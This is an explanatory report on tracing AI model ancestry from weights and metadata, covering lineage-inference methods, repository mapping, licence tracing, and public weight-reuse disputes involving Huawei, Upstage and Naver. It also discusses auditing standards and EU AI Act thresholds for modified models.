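Drawing a tree also requires telling a parent and child apart from two siblings. A parent should have a low cosine and its child a high one, while two siblings should both have high cosines. Li and colleagues classified language-model pairs using a threshold learned from other families. Their balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of pair equal weight, was 82.4%, considerably lower than their accuracy on direction. Their method therefore can't yet fully replace MoTHer, which returns a complete tree, but their way of finding the root might well improve such a tree.

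### Upload dates

When the weights don't clearly show which of two models is the parent, upload dates may. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* found that the parent had the earlier date in 99.73% of the known parent-child pairs on Hugging Face. Upload dates were more accurate than kurtosis, the norm or a single witness, although the figures come from different sets of models. But an older model can be uploaded later, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can choose when to upload it.

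The same paper combines dates with distances to solve the sibling problem. If a developer has uploaded successive checkpoints from one training run, each model's parent should be the closest model with an earlier date. If the developer has trained many versions from one starting point, the parent should be the earliest of several close neighbours, even if a sibling is closer. The method distinguishes these two patterns by how the weights changed over time.

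### Models with more than one parent

MoTHer's trees can't represent a model made by averaging several others, but Horwitz and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on such models. They took three unrelated ViTs and averaged the weights of each pair to make three merged models. They then fine-tuned five models from each of the six (three originals and three merged), and sorted all 30 results into the correct six groups.

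To find the parents of a merged model, the researchers measured the cosine between its fine-tunes and the average of each original ViT's fine-tunes. For the merger of the ViTs called ImageNet and DINO, the cosine was 0.976 with ImageNet, 0.192 with DINO and -0.001 with the unrelated third model. The results for the other mergers were equally clear, so the researchers identified every pair of parents correctly. But the cosines don't show how much each parent contributed. ImageNet and DINO each contributed half, and the cosine with ImageNet was presumably higher because its weights are larger.

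Most real mergers would be harder to trace. *modelDNA* (2026) notes that people usually merge fine-tunes of the same base, and that the weights of these fine-tunes have cosine similarities of 0.99 or more with each other. A merged model would have a high cosine similarity to all its close relatives, including its parents, so the highest similarities might not belong to the true parents.

*modelDNA* instead finds the mixture that best reproduces the merged weights. If one parent has the weights 1 and 4, the other has 3 and 2, and the merged model has 2.5 and 2.5, the only mixture that fits is 25% of the first parent and 75% of the second. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the method samples about 500,000 weights from each model and uses least squares to find the shares that minimise the total squared error. Some popular merging methods drop or change individual weights, but *modelDNA* reports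 that this only makes the fit less exact and doesn't bias the estimated shares.

The method needs samples from the parents. If a parent is missing from the reference database, least squares still returns the best mixture of the models in the database, and a large remaining error may be the only sign that something is wrong.

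## How can model hosts map the models they store?

A company that hosts models has all their weights, so it could search the whole collection for related models. It could start with its existing records, but these are incomplete and mostly unchecked.

### What the records contain

In a 2024 count by Horwitz and colleagues, over 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no heritage information. Where this information exists, it comes mainly from the uploaders. Each repository can have a model card, a text file that describes the model and begins with a block of metadata. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the "base_model" field in this block names the parent, using a single model ID or, for a merged model, a list. Unless the uploader specifies the relationship, the site infers whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised copy or a merge. It then shows the parent on the model's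 page and lets users search for other models derived from that parent.

Hugging Face also advises uploaders to use this field to link quantised copies to the original, so that they appear in the site's model tree. But the field is optional, and *modelDNA* notes that nobody verifies it. Some links exist only because someone other than the uploader supplied them. For example, in *add base model metadata*, Hugging Face employee davanstrien proposed a missing link so that the site could draw a model tree, and the repository's maintainers accepted it.

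The gaps remain even as the site has grown. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected metadata for 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026. They searched the base-model tags and several other fields, and found valid links for 750,495 models, or 29%. Some of the other 1.8 million must have been trained from scratch and so have no parent, but the metadata doesn't show how many.

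A model card may not contain useful information. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models, with a median length of about 238 words. A child model's card was on average half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivative models had cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them.

A model can also depend on others without inheriting their weights. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced everything upstream of several recent releases, including datasets and the models that helped make them. It found 409 upstream items for Olmo 3 Instruct. Only 7.3% of the 9,112 links in the combined graph rested on Hugging Face cards alone, and the rest were documented at least partly elsewhere. *Model Maps* (2026) draws similar charts for models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3. A map made from weights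 would miss most of these links, because a model that only generated training data passes on no weights.

### The Model Atlas

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* proposes one graph for all public models. Each node is a model, with its weights, its measured abilities and details such as its licence and upload date. Each arrow is a change that turned one set of weights into another, and can be labelled with the type of change, the training data and the settings. A merged model has an arrow from each of its parents, so the graph isn't a tree. It has no loops, because no model can be its own ancestor.

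The Atlas researchers want to infer missing links between models from their weights, because stricter documentation rules would not supply those links for the millions of models already online. Watermarks that each contributor adds in turn, as Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026) propose in *LineageMark*, would not supply them either.

The published map covers about 63,000 models in 28 separate groups, roughly 4% of the 1.5 million models then on Hugging Face. It uses documented links between models, so it shows what an atlas could look like but not how much of one researchers can infer without that documentation.

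The method fills in missing links using regularities in how people upload models. Besides the rules about upload dates and successive checkpoints, it has a rule for copies. An exact copy of a popular base is as far from every other model as the original is, so distance can't show which of the two is another model's parent. Quantised copies cause nearly the same problem. The method keeps one original and assumes that its copies have no children, which was true of 99.41% of the quantised models with documented relationships.

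The researchers tested the method on parts of three real families. The table gives the percentage of models for which each method found the recorded parent. The "most popular parent" method assigns every model to the parent with the most children.

| Family | Most popular parent | MoTHer | Atlas method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.0 | 32.8 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.0 | 19.3 | 80.4 |
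| Stable Diffusion 2 | 36.8 | 50.5 | 85.1 |

The rule about quantised copies mattered most in the Llama family, where accuracy fell to 36.6% without it. These rules don't help everywhere, since removing the one about exact duplicates slightly raised accuracy in the Stable Diffusion family, to 88.8%.

These figures may not carry over to a whole repository. To limit downloads, the researchers kept at most three childless models per parent, which left hundreds of models instead of tens of thousands. They also scored the answers against the uploaders' declarations, so a correct inference would count as an error if the uploader had named the wrong parent.

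### Merged models in the graph

Wei and colleagues counted 14,455 merged models, about 2% of their network. Popular merging tools list a merged model's parents on its model card, so the Atlas method can usually copy these links instead of inferring them. Without this step, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 3.8 percentage points.

If a model's card doesn't list its parents, a host can estimate them with *modelDNA*. It scores the model by how much the best-fitting mixture of candidate parents reduces the error left by the best single parent. An exact merge scores close to 1, and a merge with later fine-tuning scores about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tune still scores about 0.25, because adding an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little. The tool therefore reports a merge only at 0.30 or above, a fairly small margin over an ordinary fine-tune. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated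 shares were within 0.011 of the true ones. For another, whose mixture varied by layer, the estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the recipe.

"Merge" can mean different things in the records. Wei and colleagues' network includes Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B as a merge of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and SigLIP 2, an image model. Nvidia could not have averaged the two models' weights, because their matrices have different shapes, so it presumably joined the models as separate parts.

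Links like this may help explain why the largest connected group in the network has 299,490 models and includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, which have separate origins. Two models in the same group are therefore not necessarily related. A host that wants to pass on information about a model should follow the arrows and pass it only to that model's descendants.

### Making a million models manageable

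A million models make about 500 billion pairs. One computer comparing a thousand pairs per second would need about 16 years. It would also have to read the weights, which take up about 15 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

A model host can skip most pairwise comparisons. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) presents a storage system called zLLM, also known as ZipLLM. When a new model's records don't name a base, zLLM rules out every base whose matrices have different shapes and compares the model with those that remain, often fewer than five. At five comparisons each, a million models would need 5 million comparisons, 100,000 times fewer than for all pairs.

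The comparison itself counts how many binary digits differ between corresponding weights. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, a weight that training changes from about 0.0100 to 0.0102 looks like this:

```
base          0 01111000 0100100
fine-tune     0 01111000 0100111
difference    0 00000000 0000011
```

The bit distance between two models is the average number of binary digits, out of 16, that differ between their corresponding weights. It was above 6 for models from different families, but only about 4 for the closely related Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 4 and correctly classified 93.5% of pairs as same-family or not.

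A host can map its models without reading whole files. A file in the common safetensors format begins with a list of its matrices and their positions, so the tool *modelDNA* can request just the parts it needs. It reads 32 short runs of weights from each matrix, at positions that depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size. The tool therefore samples models with matching shapes at the same positions and can compare the samples directly. Reading a 7-billion-parameter model this way takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes.

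The resulting signature takes about 1.5 megabytes, so signatures for a million such models would need about 1.5 terabytes. Sampling also works on compressed files. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the 16-bit original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

Once a host knows which family each model belongs to, it can look for each model's parent within that family. The Mistral-7B family in the Atlas data had about 17,500 models, which form 153 million possible pairs. The Atlas method represents each model by 100 randomly chosen neurons. Using so few neurons barely affected its accuracy, and it reconstructs graphs of thousands of models in seconds.

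These shortcuts miss some relatives. Filtering by shape would separate Llama 3.1 8B from its pruned descendant, Llama 3.2 3B. It could also reject an ordinary fine-tune whose developer added words to the vocabulary, because that enlarges the embedding matrix. A host should therefore record a shape mismatch as "not compared" rather than "unrelated". *modelDNA* follows this principle when two models have different numbers of layers.

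Sampling the same positions also fails if someone has shuffled the neurons. *modelDNA* therefore includes some layers' singular values, which shuffling doesn't change. A host could use the quick methods on every upload and reserve the slower tests for models someone has reason to question.

### What a host could do with the map

The strongest evidence is for saving storage. Wang and colleagues tested zLLM on 1,742 models totaling 20.16 terabytes. zLLM removes exact copies of files and matrices, then stores each remaining fine-tune as its bitwise difference from a base. Most digits in the difference are zero, as in the example above, so the difference compresses well. This saved 49.5% of the space, compared with 34.6% for removing duplicate files and compressing each model separately. Users still get exactly the file the developer uploaded.

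All the models in the test came from five popular families, so the saving would probably be lower for a more varied collection. When zLLM can't find a similar base, it compresses the model without one.

A wrong link does the least harm when it is used for storage. If zLLM chose the wrong base, combining that base with the stored difference would still reproduce the right file, and the difference would take up more space. However, the host would have to keep a copy of each base for as long as it stored fine-tunes that depend on it, even if the uploader deleted the original.

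Hosts can already trace licences where uploaders have declared the parent model. Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child had different licences in about 48,000 (15%) of the 320,065 declared links they checked. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, but the most common changes from it were to Apache 2.0 and MIT, which have no such condition. Not every change breaks the parent's terms, but a host could use a list of changes to decide which models to look at first. Inferred links would extend the search to models with no declared parent, though Laufer and colleagues didn't test this.

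Predicting a missing licence is less useful. The Atlas researchers filled in missing licences with the most common one among a model's siblings, and this matched the real entry 85% of the time. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports accuracy 19.8% higher than simpler baselines for the same task. Both methods predict what the uploader would have written, which may not be what the parent's licence requires. For example, if every sibling omits Gemma's terms, the predicted licence will omit them too.

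The evidence that *modelDNA* can check declared parents is promising but limited. In its developers' test, it compared 15 models, whose origins the publishing organisations had documented, with eight possible bases each. It identified all 13 true parents and made no false matches in the other 107 comparisons. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.8%, or about 28,000 false matches in a million unrelated pairs. The project's published graph of inferred links covers 55 models.

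Nobody seems to have tested the remaining uses on a real repository. The Atlas researchers propose passing on warnings, such as telling users of a model's descendants about a bias found in that model. This would need reliable links over several generations, since over 5% of the language models in their data are at least five steps from the root. If each link had an 80% chance of being right and the errors were independent, a chain of three would be entirely correct only 51% of the time. Many wrong links would still lead back to the correct base, though, so warnings about a family's base should be more reliable than warnings about a model in the middle of the tree.

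A warning should also ask users to test for the flaw, because fine-tuning might have removed it or made it worse.

A host might also restore deleted models. In the Atlas data, 1,612 of 33,870 parent models had disappeared from the site. One of them, the original repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, left 3,038 broken references. The researchers reconnected its descendants by hand and suggested that base-weight recovery could restore the missing weights. They didn't try this on a deleted model, but Spectral DeTuning recovered Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the benchmark.

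### What publishers should assume

The method that could restore a deleted base model could also expose one that its publisher never meant to release. A publisher who releases several merged LoRA fine-tunes should therefore assume that others can recover their last common ancestor.

The safest plan is to make this ancestor a model the publisher would be willing to release, such as one that has already had safety training. Nobody seems to have tested this precaution, or full fine-tuning of each variant, against an attacker who adapts to it.

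Every variant released over the life of a base model counts, including those a partner makes and publishes. Two early releases may not be enough to identify the base weights, but a third could be, even if it comes years later from another team in the same company. Separately publishing the adapter for even one merged model would reveal the base weights immediately.

Removing a variant after release doesn't solve the problem, because people who downloaded it can keep their copies or upload them again. Wang and colleagues found that about 1.18 million of the 5.69 million model files on Hugging Face were exact duplicates, often because users had re-uploaded models without changing them. A publisher therefore has to decide which variants to release before releasing the first one.

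A public map could make recovery easier by showing an attacker which models descend from the same missing base. But the host could use the same information to warn a publisher before releasing a new upload that differs from the publisher's earlier models by low-rank changes and matches no public base. This is a suggestion that none of the systems described here implements.

### Keeping inferred links separate

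About one in five inferred parents was wrong in the Atlas tests. On a public page, such an error could credit the wrong developer, attach a warning to a sound model or suggest that its uploader had broken a licence. *modelDNA* considers a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, and accepts more missed relationships to avoid it.

The tool names a parent only when its estimated probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports that the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. If two closely related bases fit almost equally well, as Mistral-7B-v0.1 and v0.3 may, it reports a tie. It flags a declared parent only if the weights strongly contradict the declaration, and it doesn't flag a model just because no parent is declared.

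A host should also show declared and inferred links separately. A declared link could include who added it and when. An inferred link needs the method, the score and the list of candidates, because even a high score can only identify the best match among the models the host checked. When the two conflict, the host can show both and invite the uploader to explain.

Storing inferred parents in a separate field from the parents uploaders declare would also protect future research. The Atlas researchers and Li and colleagues both used Hugging Face's records as the correct answers when they tested their methods. If the site put both kinds of parent in one field, later studies would partly be testing new methods against the predictions of older ones.

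## What can auditors conclude from weight evidence in a dispute?

Since July 2025, at least three companies have faced public accusations that their models reused another developer's weights. All three accusations cited similarity scores above 0.92. One accuser apologised within days, one company admitted the reuse, and one dispute seems to have ended without a ruling.

### Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

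Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The paper, Yoon and colleagues' *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compares how widely the attention weights spread in each layer. On this measure, the two models had a correlation of 0.927. zhangxinyue (2025) reported in TMTPost that the GitHub post also cited a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code.

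Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the next day that it had built the model by further training another company's model. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab also said it had followed the relevant standards when referencing other open-source code. The Decoder reported that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub. No court or outside examiner appears to have settled the dispute.

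The copyright notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, but a developer can run borrowed code on weights that it trained itself. The correlation is weak evidence too. In Chen and colleagues' retest of the method, five of 27 pairs from different developers scored above 0.927. If that rate is right, a score this high is at most about five times as likely for a descendant as for an unrelated model. Someone who had put the chance of copying at 5% should then raise it to about 22%. (The retest may have had an implementation problem, so this is only a rough guide.)

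### Upstage's Solar Open 100B

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a competition to develop national foundation models. KoreaTechDesk reported that entrants must start from random weights and be able to trace the whole training process. On 1 January 2026, Seokhyun Ko, who heads the startup Sionic AI, claimed that one entry, Upstage's Solar Open 100B, derived from GLM-4.5-Air by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights.

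Normalisation layers such as LayerNorm keep the numbers that pass through a model within a stable range. Each has a list of scaling factors, which usually start at 1 and stay positive, so lists from unrelated models point in roughly the same direction. Here are two invented lists:

```
model 1     1.0   1.2   0.8   1.0
model 2     1.1   0.9   1.0   1.0
```

Their cosine similarity is 0.98, although model 2 has a low factor where model 1 has its highest. Correlation subtracts each list's average before comparing them, and it gives -0.5. In longer lists, if the factors in each vary independently by about 18% around a positive average, the expected cosine is about 0.968, the same as Ko's figure. (This is a calculation, not a measurement of either model.)

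Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, made essentially this argument at a public briefing on 2 January. KoreaTechDesk reported that the company had also calculated correlations and found no sign of shared training. Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, told the outlet that cosine similarity alone could not establish plagiarism.

Some of the company's other arguments were weaker. Digital Today reported that Kim said the disputed weights made up about 0.0004% of the model, and that this showed the other 99.9996% was completely different. However, the size of the part Ko examined is not evidence of whether the rest differs. KoreaTechDesk instead reported that only 0.0004% of the parameters matched. Digital Today's version seems more likely, because 0.0004% of 100 billion is 400,000, and a model with 50 layers and two lists of 4,096 scaling factors per layer would have about 410,000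 scaling factors.

Kim also compared the tokenizers. Solar Open's vocabulary has 196,000 entries and the other model's has about 150,000, with about 80,000 in common. He reported the overlap as 41%, well below the 70% or more that he said was typical within a family. That is the share of the larger vocabulary, and the share of the smaller one is 53%. A different tokenizer also doesn't rule out inherited weights, since Zhang and Goldstein replaced a Qwen model's tokenizer and kept its other weights.

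The training records were better evidence. Upstage showed logs, checkpoints and loss curves. The error started high and fell gradually, whereas a model that started from GLM-4.5-Air's weights should have had a much lower error from the beginning. A company could invent a loss curve, but checkpoints are harder to fake, because an examiner can run each one and compare its weights with those of the alleged source.

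Ko apologised on 3 January and said that he had gone public before doing further checks. The ministry later examined the technical reports and found that Upstage had designed and trained its model itself, according to a translated briefing in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Some evaluators criticised how Upstage had credited its references but didn't consider this a reason to disqualify it.

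### Naver Cloud's vision encoder

A second accusation in the same competition turned out to be correct. In early January 2026, developers compared the vision encoder (the part that processes images) in Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B with the one in Alibaba's Qwen models. NewsSpace (2026) reported a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a correlation of at least 98.98%. The correlation makes this much stronger evidence than Ko's figure, because a high correlation can't result merely from both sets of weights being positive.

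Naver acknowledged using Qwen's encoder, as Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project* reported. The company said it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one was a small part of the system. This explanation came too late for the evaluation, and on 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver for failing to meet the originality requirement.

The ministry didn't need the similarity scores to reach this decision, because Naver had stated in its own technical report that it used the weights of existing open models for its video and audio encoders. The vice minister also said that the open-source licence was not a problem, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). Naver had broken a competition rule requiring teams to train the weights themselves.

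The ministry described the encoder weights as frozen, meaning Naver had not trained them further. A frozen copy should match its source almost perfectly, so a cosine similarity of 99.51% suggests either that the developers compared the encoder with a closely related version or that Naver changed it slightly. News reports disagree about which Qwen version the encoder came from. The score was high enough to identify the model family, but not necessarily the exact source.

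Naver responded to the controversy by saying it could switch to its own encoder. In June, Naver Cloud (2026) described a smaller model, HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, with a vision encoder of about 637 million parameters that it had trained from random weights.

### When most matches are wrong

When auditors search a large collection for relatives of a model, even an accurate test can produce more false matches than true ones. Suppose that five of 1,000 candidates are true relatives. A test that detects 99% of relatives and wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models would produce about five true matches and ten false ones, so only about a third of its matches would be right.

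The table gives this illustrative example and two variations. The second row uses the detection and false-positive rates that He and colleagues measured for their fingerprint, GATE, on 120 pairs.

| Relatives detected | False-positive rate | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 90% | 4.44% | 4.5 | 44 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 5 | 0.1 | 98% |

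A second test can remove most of the false matches. If it had the same error rates as the first test in the table, and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, retesting the 15 matches would leave about 4.9 true matches and 0.1 false ones. But two tests that respond to a shared design could make the same mistakes. For example, comparing a second set of LayerNorm weights would not have independently checked Ko's claim.

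The same problem can arise without a formal search if an accuser compares a suspect model with dozens of models, or with many parts of one model, and publishes only the highest score. An auditor should therefore ask for every comparison, including those that found nothing, and for scores from unrelated models of the same design.

An accusation may also rest on other evidence, which makes a true relationship more likely before anyone compares the weights. For example, a suspect model whose technical report names the source is much more likely to be related to it than a model that was just one of 1,000 in a search.

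### Returning a set of possible sources

A search that names only the best match can miss real sources, since a model may have both a parent and a grandparent in the collection, or several parents if someone merged them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* proposes MPS, a method that returns a set of possible sources, which may be empty.

MPS compares models' outputs without using their weights, so the examiner needs to be able to run the target and all the candidates on the same prompts. The main tests used up to 100,000 incomplete sentences as prompts. For each prompt, MPS calculates how far every candidate's output is from the target's. One version compares the next token each model predicts, and another compares the meaning of their responses.

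Suppose four candidates have average distances of 0.60, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.30. MPS first tests whether the fourth candidate is closer than chance would explain. For each prompt separately, it shuffles the four distances among the candidates, which removes any consistent difference between them. It repeats this 1,000 times. If a candidate stands out as much as the fourth one did in at most 5% of the shuffles, MPS adds the fourth candidate to the set. It then repeats the test on the other three and stops when none stands out.

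With enough prompts, the set MPS returns should contain every true source among the candidates at least 95% of the time, or at another rate the user chooses. This guarantee doesn't limit the number of unrelated models in the set, since a set containing every candidate would also meet it. A separate result shows that MPS will almost certainly return exactly the right set if there are enough prompts and every true source is closer to the target than every unrelated model by a clear margin.

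That condition may not hold in a dispute. Two unrelated models are rarely equally close to a target, and with 100,000 prompts even the gap between 0.60 and 0.62 might be statistically significant. A model could also closely resemble another after learning from its answers, without inheriting any of its weights.

In the paper's tests, which used 455 Hugging Face models with up to 3 billion parameters, MPS nevertheless added few unrelated models to its sets. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the sets contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. For models with at most one ancestor in the pool, larger pools made the results somewhat worse, probably because they were more likely to include similar models from the same family.

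The paper also compared MPS with methods that test each candidate separately. With 50 candidates, the activation-based method REEF did poorly at deciding whether a model had any source in the pool. The paper attributes this to false matches, since one false match is enough to flag a model that has no source there. MPS did much better, with precision and recall both above 0.97.

The paper suggests using the p-value from the first test as a "non-infringement score", with higher values favouring the accused. The score averaged above 0.85 when no true source was among the candidates and close to zero when one was. However, it isn't the probability that the developer copied nothing. It would also be high if the real source was missing from the candidates, so the defendant shouldn't choose them.

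### Proving kinship without publishing weights

MPS doesn't require weights, but the examiner must be able to query the models. A developer might want to prove that two models are related without giving anyone access to either. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) proposes a way to do this based on how models refuse harmful requests.

The fingerprint is a list of numbers called the refusal vector. To compute it, auditors run the model on harmful and harmless prompts and record its activations at the last token of each prompt. In each layer, they subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scale the result to length 1. They then average these directions over the middle layers. The fingerprint therefore requires suitable prompts and the model's activations as well as its weights, and it depends on the model having learned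 to refuse.

Xu and Sheng tested the vector on 76 derivatives from six families, and it identified the right family every time. Fine-tunes had cosine similarities of 0.68 to 0.93 with their original models, and quantised copies had 0.97 or more. Eight independently trained models had similarities close to zero with one another. However, eight models make only 28 pairs, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1%, the rate that produced ten false matches in the earlier example.

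Each developer would turn its model's refusal vector into a short code called a SimHash to compare models privately. Everyone uses the same 512 random planes through the origin, and each binary digit records which side of one plane the vector lies on. Similar vectors mostly fall on the same sides. If two codes agree on 448 of 512 digits, or 87.5%, their adjusted similarity is 0.75. Unrelated vectors should agree on about half, which gives an adjusted similarity of about 0.

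A developer could publish a false code, so the proposal adds a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The process has three stages:

1. Software converts the whole calculation, from weights to code, into a form suitable for the proof. This also produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. The developer runs the calculation on its private weights and publishes the code with a proof.
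3. Anyone can use the second key to check that the code came from that calculation.

If both parties to a dispute did this, an auditor could compare their codes without seeing either model. But the proof covers only the weights the developer chose to use. A dishonest developer could run the calculation on a different model from the one it offers to customers, so an auditor would also need proof that the two models are the same.

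Xu and Sheng describe these schemes as theoretical and point out that proofs for models with billions of weights pose serious engineering problems. They suggest two simpler alternatives: publishing the code without a proof, or giving the fingerprints to a trusted third party that compares them during a dispute. Without a proof, someone could design a misleading code. Using a third party is probably the most practical option today, and one that held the full weights could also run stronger tests.

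### Grading the possible conclusions

Auditors can draw some conclusions from weights with much more confidence than others.

| Conclusion | Support from weights | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The models share an origin | Strong, with a well-calibrated test | Records of the random seed and starting weights |
| One is the direct parent of the other | Moderate, if all likely parents are available | Training configuration and a checksum of the starting file |
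| Model A came before model B | Weak to moderate | Dated checkpoints from both developers |
| Someone breached a licence | None without other evidence | The terms, how they applied and what the developer did |
| A safety flaw carried over | Only a reason to test | The same safety tests on both models |

A test is well calibrated if its false-positive rate is known for unrelated models of the same design. An exact p-value meets this standard. A similarity score meets it only if the auditor has scores from enough independently trained models.

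Direct parentage is harder to establish because a developer may have started from an intermediate version that it never released. The training configuration usually lists the starting weights file. If the developer also kept that file's checksum, an auditor can confirm which version it was.

Dated checkpoints can help auditors judge whether one model was derived from another and, if so, which came from which. A developer could publish a checksum of each checkpoint on the day it saved the file. The checksum reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer can later produce the file and show that it existed by that date. If the checkpoints lead gradually from random weights to the finished model, without a sudden jump towards the alleged source, copying becomes much less plausible. Dates alone prove less, because someone could have had private access to a model before its release.

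To show how a model was trained, developers have to plan ahead and keep records. Researchers have designed records called proof of learning that let others check a training run, but *Training Leaves Traces* points out that already released models lack the necessary transcripts. Upstage could answer the accusation within a day because it had kept its logs and checkpoints.

A licence claim requires the most evidence beyond the weights. The claimant must show that the developer used the protected model rather than just a common ancestor, that the licence applied to that use, and that the developer broke its terms. Even proven reuse may be lawful, as in Naver's case, where the licence allowed it and only the competition's rules prohibited it.

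An auditor can use ancestry only to decide where to look for safety flaws, and still needs to run the same tests on both models. Xu and Sheng suggest that their fingerprint could also reveal whether someone has removed a model's safety training. In two models altered to stop refusing, similarity to the original fell to about 0.5. But such a score is not a clear sign of tampering, because a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on another model's answers scored nearly as low, between 0.53 and 0.63, against four other descendants of the same base.

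### When a modified model creates duties under EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), someone who modifies another company's model also takes on such duties if the modification is large enough, with an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The duties then cover only the modification, unless the Act classifies the model as posing systemic risk.

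If the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk.

A standard estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A modifier who continued training all of the model's weights would cross the threshold at about 5 trillion tokens.

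An auditor can count the parameters in a released file but not the tokens the developer used. The auditor can't infer the token count from the distance between the original and modified weights either, because that distance depends on the learning rate, the data and the type of training.

Weight comparisons can still help identify the original model, whose training computation is the baseline for measuring the modification. They can also raise doubts about a developer's account. If a company says it fine-tuned a model briefly but the cosine similarity between the two models' weights is only 0.6, an auditor has good reason to ask for the training logs. Those logs, together with records of how many processors the company used and for how long, could show whether it crossed the threshold.
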